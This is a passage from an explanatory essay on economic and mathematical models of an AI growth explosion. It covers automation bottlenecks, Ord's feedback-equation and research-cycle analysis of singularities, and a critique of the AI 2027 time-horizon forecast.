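If ε is 1, the right-hand side is zero and AI need not take over any new tasks. If ε is 0.3, the ratio of AI tasks to human tasks must rise fivefold for every tenfold increase in AI workers. If AI starts with half of all tasks, it must do 83% of them when there are ten times as many AI workers, 96% at a hundred times as many, and 99.2% at a thousand times as many.

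This requirement is demanding at the current pace of investment. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is a tenfold increase in just under two years. If the number of AI workers grew at that rate, AI would have to go from doing half of all tasks to doing 83% in the same two years. Better software would increase the number of AI workers even faster, which would make the requirement stricter. A singularity involves an unlimited number of AI workers, so the share of tasks left to people would have to reach zero by the time it occurred.

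Davidson and colleagues list the pace at which AI can take on new tasks among the things that will decide whether an explosion happens, but they don't derive that pace. They describe their result as a claim about what is possible. Their reply therefore shows that an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion, but it gives no reason to expect automation to happen fast enough to cause one.

Jones and Tonetti derive the speed of automation, since firms in their model automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. But this requires a curve that describes how machines' advantage over workers declines from the easiest task to automate to the hardest. They chose the curve's mathematical form and fitted it to the years from 1950 to 2023, when the share of tasks done by machines rose from a third to about four-fifths. Whether growth explodes depends on the remaining fifth. There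 are no data for those tasks, so they try three different assumptions.

Tadepalli's estimate from the previous section gives some idea of the speed in one field. If AI took over 60% of the remaining research tasks every 131 days, the human share would fall from half to less than 1% in two years, much faster than necessary. But that estimate comes mostly from software tasks, while Vollrath's argument is about whichever product improves most slowly.

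### Hard to automate or impossible?

Jones and Tonetti consider three alternative assumptions, which are that machines can eventually do every task, that they approach this without ever reaching it, and that a few per cent of tasks always need people. If machines can do every task at some price, ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, stops mattering once they do them all, because doubling every machine then doubles output whatever the value of ε. But if 5% of tasks always need a person, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold when ε is 0.3. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

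Trammell and Korinek explain why a task that is merely hard to automate doesn't stay with people for ever. Rising wages eventually make even an expensive machine worth buying. In their model, firms start to build robots that can do all human work once

capital per worker > cost of a robot that replaces one worker × α / (1 − α)

where α is the exponent on ordinary equipment. If α is a third and the robot costs $1 million, this happens when capital per worker passes $500,000. If the robot costs $10 million, it happens at $5 million, which takes another 116 years if capital per worker grows by 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that an economy of rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, whether or not it is close.

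This argument works only if a machine can do the job at some price. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. Rewiring is difficult, but customers care only that it is done properly. A football match between robots would be a different product, however well they played. Trammell and Korinek mention similar cases, such as childcare and religious services, where people may want a human being. Jobs like these, unlike rewiring, are the real candidates for permanent bottlenecks, because better machines might not change people's preferences.

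We may not be able to tell from the next few decades of data which case we are in. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past business trends, the three assumptions give practically the same growth for 75 years.

Permanent demand for human services would also limit some kinds of growth more than others. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, so the stock of machines can grow very fast, but consumer goods and services still need human work. If consumer production is Cobb–Douglas with α at a third and the machines used in it grow by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 10% a year. If ε is below 1 in consumer production, consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, however many machines there are. In the exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson likewise distinguished human consumption from what AI systems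 and robots might consume, and thought the latter could keep growing by 30% a year for longer.

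## Does the explosion survive a different feedback equation?

Like the elasticity of substitution, the feedback equation is a modelling choice that can create or prevent an explosion. With dX/dt = aX^φ, a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord examines how much of that result comes from feedback and how much from raising X to a power.

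### How long does it take to reach infinity?

Ord lets the speed of progress be any function of the current level:

dX/dt = f(X)

At a given level, X needs a time of dX/f(X) to rise by a small amount dX. Adding up these times from the starting level X₀ gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dX / f(X), from X₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, X becomes infinite on that date. Otherwise, X is finite at every date, however fast it grows. Both cases require f to stay positive, because X cannot grow past a level where f is zero. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive the same condition from a classical mathematical test.

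Growth explodes only if infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On the φ = 1.1 path, the doublings shorten fast enough for this to happen within 500 years. But doublings can keep getting shorter without an explosion. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, there are about 12,000 doublings in the first ten years and about 270 million in the first twenty, but infinitely many would take forever. The equation dX/dt = X log X behaves roughly like this and gives double-exponential growth, like Trammell's economy with a speed limit on progress.

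For a comparison with the φ = 1.1 path, let X start at 1 and growth at 2% a year, and take

dX/dt = 0.02X × (1 + 0.1 log X)

On the power-law path, every doubling of X multiplies the growth rate by about 1.07, so the increases compound, whereas here every doubling adds the same 0.14 percentage points.

| Year | Power law, φ = 1.1 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 165 | 137 |
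| 300 | 9,537 | 3,719 |
| 400 | 9.8 million | 210,000 |
| 500 | infinite | 29 million |

After a century, the power-law and logarithmic paths are almost the same. But in year 500, when the power-law path reaches infinity, growth on the logarithmic path is only 5.4% a year. It reaches 30% after about 1,350 years and keeps rising, but never produces a singularity.

This limits what economists can learn from measured exponents. The exponent is the percentage by which dX/dt rises when X rises by 1%, and it starts at 1.1 on both paths. On the logarithmic path it falls to 1.04 by year 500 and then approaches 1 without reaching it, so it is above 1 at every date even though there is no singularity. Jafari and colleagues recommend that companies track this exponent as a warning sign. Their theorem is sound, but it requires the exponent to stay above some fixed number greater than 1 forever, which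 data on past progress cannot establish. Ord concludes that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for a coming singularity and one below 1 is some evidence against, but that neither is conclusive. Estimates of r for AI software have the same limitation, because at best they describe the range of progress that researchers have already seen.

The logarithmic equation would apply if X were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of X because they learn a little from one another. Progress would then be proportional to X log X. Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 for much the same reason. Ord still considers it a narrow case, because growth could easily fall back below exponential if ideas get harder to find.

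The range of parameters that lets growth accelerate forever without a singularity depends on the family of equations. Power laws have no such range. If the growth rate of X is instead proportional to (log X)^q, there is a singularity only when q is above 1, and growth accelerates forever without one for every q between 0 and 1. Nobody has good evidence about which family describes AI research.

### Improvements that arrive in cycles

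A differential equation of this kind assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company designs and trains a system, and only then uses it to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth, and argues that it matters more for a singularity than the size of the improvements.

If X starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dX/dt = X², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gain of X² instead arrives only at the end of each unit, X goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and 11 trillion. This growth is extremely fast, but each cycle adds a finite amount and only finitely many cycles fit before any date, so there can be no singularity, whatever f is. The same holds if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

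For a singularity, the cycles have to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord proves that X becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the cycle times is finite, and
- the sum of all the gains is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles are complete by any date. If the gains add up to a finite number, X never exceeds a fixed level. If the cycle times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and together they raise X past every level.

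Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for narrowly failing the other. Suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies X by 2^X. Starting from 1, X has 620 digits after four cycles, or about two years, but it never becomes infinite. Now suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to X. After a million cycles, or about 13 years, X has risen by just 14, but it becomes infinite after about 101 years. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period that people care about.

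Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known example in 1985. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then computer programs take over their work. The next doubling takes two years, but it also doubles the speed of the programs, so the one after that takes one year, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take four years in total. Hans Moravec later found that the explosion still happens if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, which is slower growth than doubling each time, but not if it is only n times as fast.

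An AI company has thousands of overlapping projects, so its progress is close to continuous, but continuous progress can still involve a delay. Suppose the speed of progress today depends on the capability of AI six months ago. Progress over the next six months then depends only on levels that AI has already reached, which are finite, so capability will still be finite six months from now. The same reasoning applies to every later six-month period. Ord notes that a singularity returns only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

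A forecaster who takes the singularity in the earlier growth models literally must explain how every necessary step, including experiments and building machines, could come to take almost no time. Ord thinks this very unlikely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organises its work, in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. The gains from rewriting it probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

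### What replaces the singularity

If cycles have a minimum length and each one multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential at a very high rate. In Ord's sketch of how this might look, AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the research, the cycles shorten and growth accelerates. Once machines do everything as fast as they can, growth is exponential again, but much faster. It then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

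The height of the ceiling is unknown, and several limits could set it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Before AI gets near that limit, progress could stall at the best performance possible with silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of training data in some fields. An explosion could therefore end far below the omniscient machine that some discussions assume. The usual power-law model has no ceiling, but Ord regards this as a by-product of the equation, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce one.

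Jafari and colleagues look for limits in engineering instead. A data centre has a fixed power supply, a fixed cooling capacity and a maximum speed for moving data between chips, and each of these limits how fast a system can improve. If improvement can never exceed a certain amount per year, growth is at most linear. They propose that operators or governments could impose such limits deliberately, for instance by capping power. A cap would work only if whoever controls it does not raise it, and growth models suggest that the incentive to raise it would be strong.

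Progress could still be fast without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration afterwards, a decade of progress would fit into each year. The mathematics does not show that even this speed-up will happen. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself would probably not start an intelligence explosion, stressing "probably".

### Infinite on which scale?

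So far X has stood for "capability", which has no single natural scale. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved roughly exponentially on the underlying scale, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning. Whether progress accelerates can therefore depend on the scale. Jafari and colleagues state that the exponent they want companies to track stays the same when test results are rescaled. That cannot be right in general, because the exponent for the chess programs is 1 on the scale of strength and 0 in Elo points.

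A singularity depends less on the choice of scale than acceleration does. If X becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord infers that researchers can ask whether a singularity is coming without agreeing on a scale, as long as the scales under discussion all go to infinity together.

Some do not. Imagine a system that fails on 4% of its tasks, and suppose engineers reduce this by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 25 at first, then 33, 50 and 100, and after four years it is infinite. Call this number X. It follows

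dX/dt = X²/100

exactly, which is the feedback equation with φ = 2. But nothing in the example feeds back into anything, and on the scale of error rates nothing unusual happens when X becomes infinite. The system has simply stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that comes from the choice of scale, and Ord warns that METR's time horizon could have one too.

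### The AI 2027 forecast

The time horizon was central to a well-known forecast published with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), an appendix to the scenario, estimated when an AI system would match the best programmer at a leading AI company while working much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended the trend in METR's horizon, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. That horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it doubled every 4.5 months.

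They then had to choose a curve. Both gave 10% to a future in which doublings get slower. Lifland split the rest equally between a constant doubling time and a "superexponential" case, and Jurkovic leaned slightly towards the constant one. In the superexponential case, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". This is the familiar feedback equation with φ at about 1.15. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

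T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. By December 2025 the forecasters had raised their estimate of T to between 5.5 and 6 months. If T is 6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months.

The starting horizon does not appear in this sum. In June 2025, titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if AI could so far manage only nanosecond-long tasks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doublings get faster as AI gets more capable. Under that rule, a curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds and later passes through 15 minutes with a doubling time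 of six months would have a first doubling of 22 years and take 217 years to reach infinity.

The answer is correct. Every explosive power law has this property, including Solow's, because the date depends only on φ and the current growth rate. But the objection does show that the date comes from two numbers: the doubling time, which METR can measure, and the 10%.

The table shows how much depends on that number when the first doubling takes six months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, which is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The figures leave out the forecast's other adjustments, such as the one for AI's help with research along the way.

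| Each doubling takes | Infinite horizon | Ten-year horizon | Ten-year horizon if no doubling takes less than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | Never | Month 223 | Month 223 |
| The same time | Never | Month 98 | Month 98 |
| 5% less | Month 120 | Month 68 | Month 68 |
| 10% less | Month 60 | Month 49 | Month 49 |
| 15% less | Month 40 | Month 37 | Month 39 |

In the last column, growth becomes exponential once the doubling time falls to one month, so the singularity disappears. With the 10% assumption, the path is the same as before for the first 50 months and 17 doublings, when the horizon reaches 16 working years. The horizon then doubles every month, so in month 60 it is about 17,000 working years instead of infinite. The forecast doesn't change, because the horizon had already reached ten years in month 49.

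Ord's minimum cycle time would slow the curve even less than this minimum doubling time, because one cycle can bring more than one doubling. The forecast therefore depends on doubling times continuing to shorten for about four years, not on a singularity. If they didn't shorten, the forecast growth would take twice as long.

### Where the 10% comes from

The forecasters gave several reasons to expect each doubling to be shorter than the last. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and early 2025, compared with seven months for the whole period since 2019. The forecasters also thought that going from one-month projects to two-month projects requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal objected that the recent speed-up could equally be a move from one exponential to a faster one, and that long projects might be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer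 examples to train on. Neither of the forecasters' reasons implies that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, or shorter by any constant percentage. The AI Futures Project conceded that "we didn’t spend much time considering different functions".

It now relies mainly on a different argument. Because METR measures tasks in human working time, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives, the curve must reach infinity on that date. titotal found an infinite horizon implausible because a person with a thousand years and internet access could accomplish a great deal, but the AI only has to do what that person could do.

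Ordinary gains in reliability can make an AI's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, infinite. Suppose its success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off above zero. On one simple curve, the 80% horizon is 10 hours if success levels off at 60%, 40 hours at 75%, 200 hours at 79%, 2,000 hours at 79.9%, and infinite at 80%.

The example supports the forecasters' claim about the shape of the curve, but it makes the infinity less significant, because an AI with an infinite 80% horizon still fails a fifth of the time here. The argument assumes that the AI will arrive, so it is not evidence about when that will happen. An exponential trend could continue for decades before it bends upwards. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but notes that the forecast is highly sensitive to the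 exact form of that growth, on which there is little data.

To choose a number, Lifland later made rough guesses about how much harder some jumps in horizon are than others, without looking at what they implied for the curve. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks suggested that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30% less. If these guesses are right, the percentage rises as the horizon lengthens, so the acceleration is mild now and strong later. The AI Futures Project still used a constant percentage, with a central value of 8%, because it found nothing better that was equally simple.

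The historical data are not enough to settle the question. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's results. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found four shapes that fit equally well. A straight trend put the date of a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, and a curved one put it between mid-2028 and early 2032. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which assumes a ceiling, to the METR data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the case for a singularity is weak on METR's scale but stronger on one that compares AI's reliability with that of people at each task length.

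More data of the same kind may not help much. Lifland expects the acceleration to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most. As AI systems solve more of these tasks, the horizon estimates also depend more on METR's modelling assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones.

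This uncertainty weakens both the forecast and titotal's critique of it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal in places demands too close a match with past data. That is fair, because a good match would not have shown that the curve was right. But if the data cannot refute a forecast, they do not support it either. After criticism from titotal and others, the group made corrections that moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, using this method, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The 27-month shift in the median is smaller than the four-year gap in the table between doublings that shorten by 10% and doublings that do not shorten.

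### Fast growth without the infinity

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original forecast and separates some of these questions. It still bends the horizon curve upwards, and its forecasts still depend heavily on that bend. With forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, a purely exponential horizon delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that the same change to the model's default settings delays superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

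In the new model, progress after full automation no longer depends on the horizon going to infinity. It comes largely from better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and it levels off at a limit of intelligence. With Lifland's central settings, research taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling in the speed of AI research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings get shorter.

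The model nevertheless gives a 26% chance, on Lifland's settings, that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Growing computing power and further gains in coding both contribute to this. Many of the model's inputs are guesses, as the group acknowledges, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But since it does not depend on anything becoming infinite, proving that a singularity is impossible would hardly change it. Evidence about how quickly AI's research taste improves, or how short a research cycle can become, could change it a great deal.
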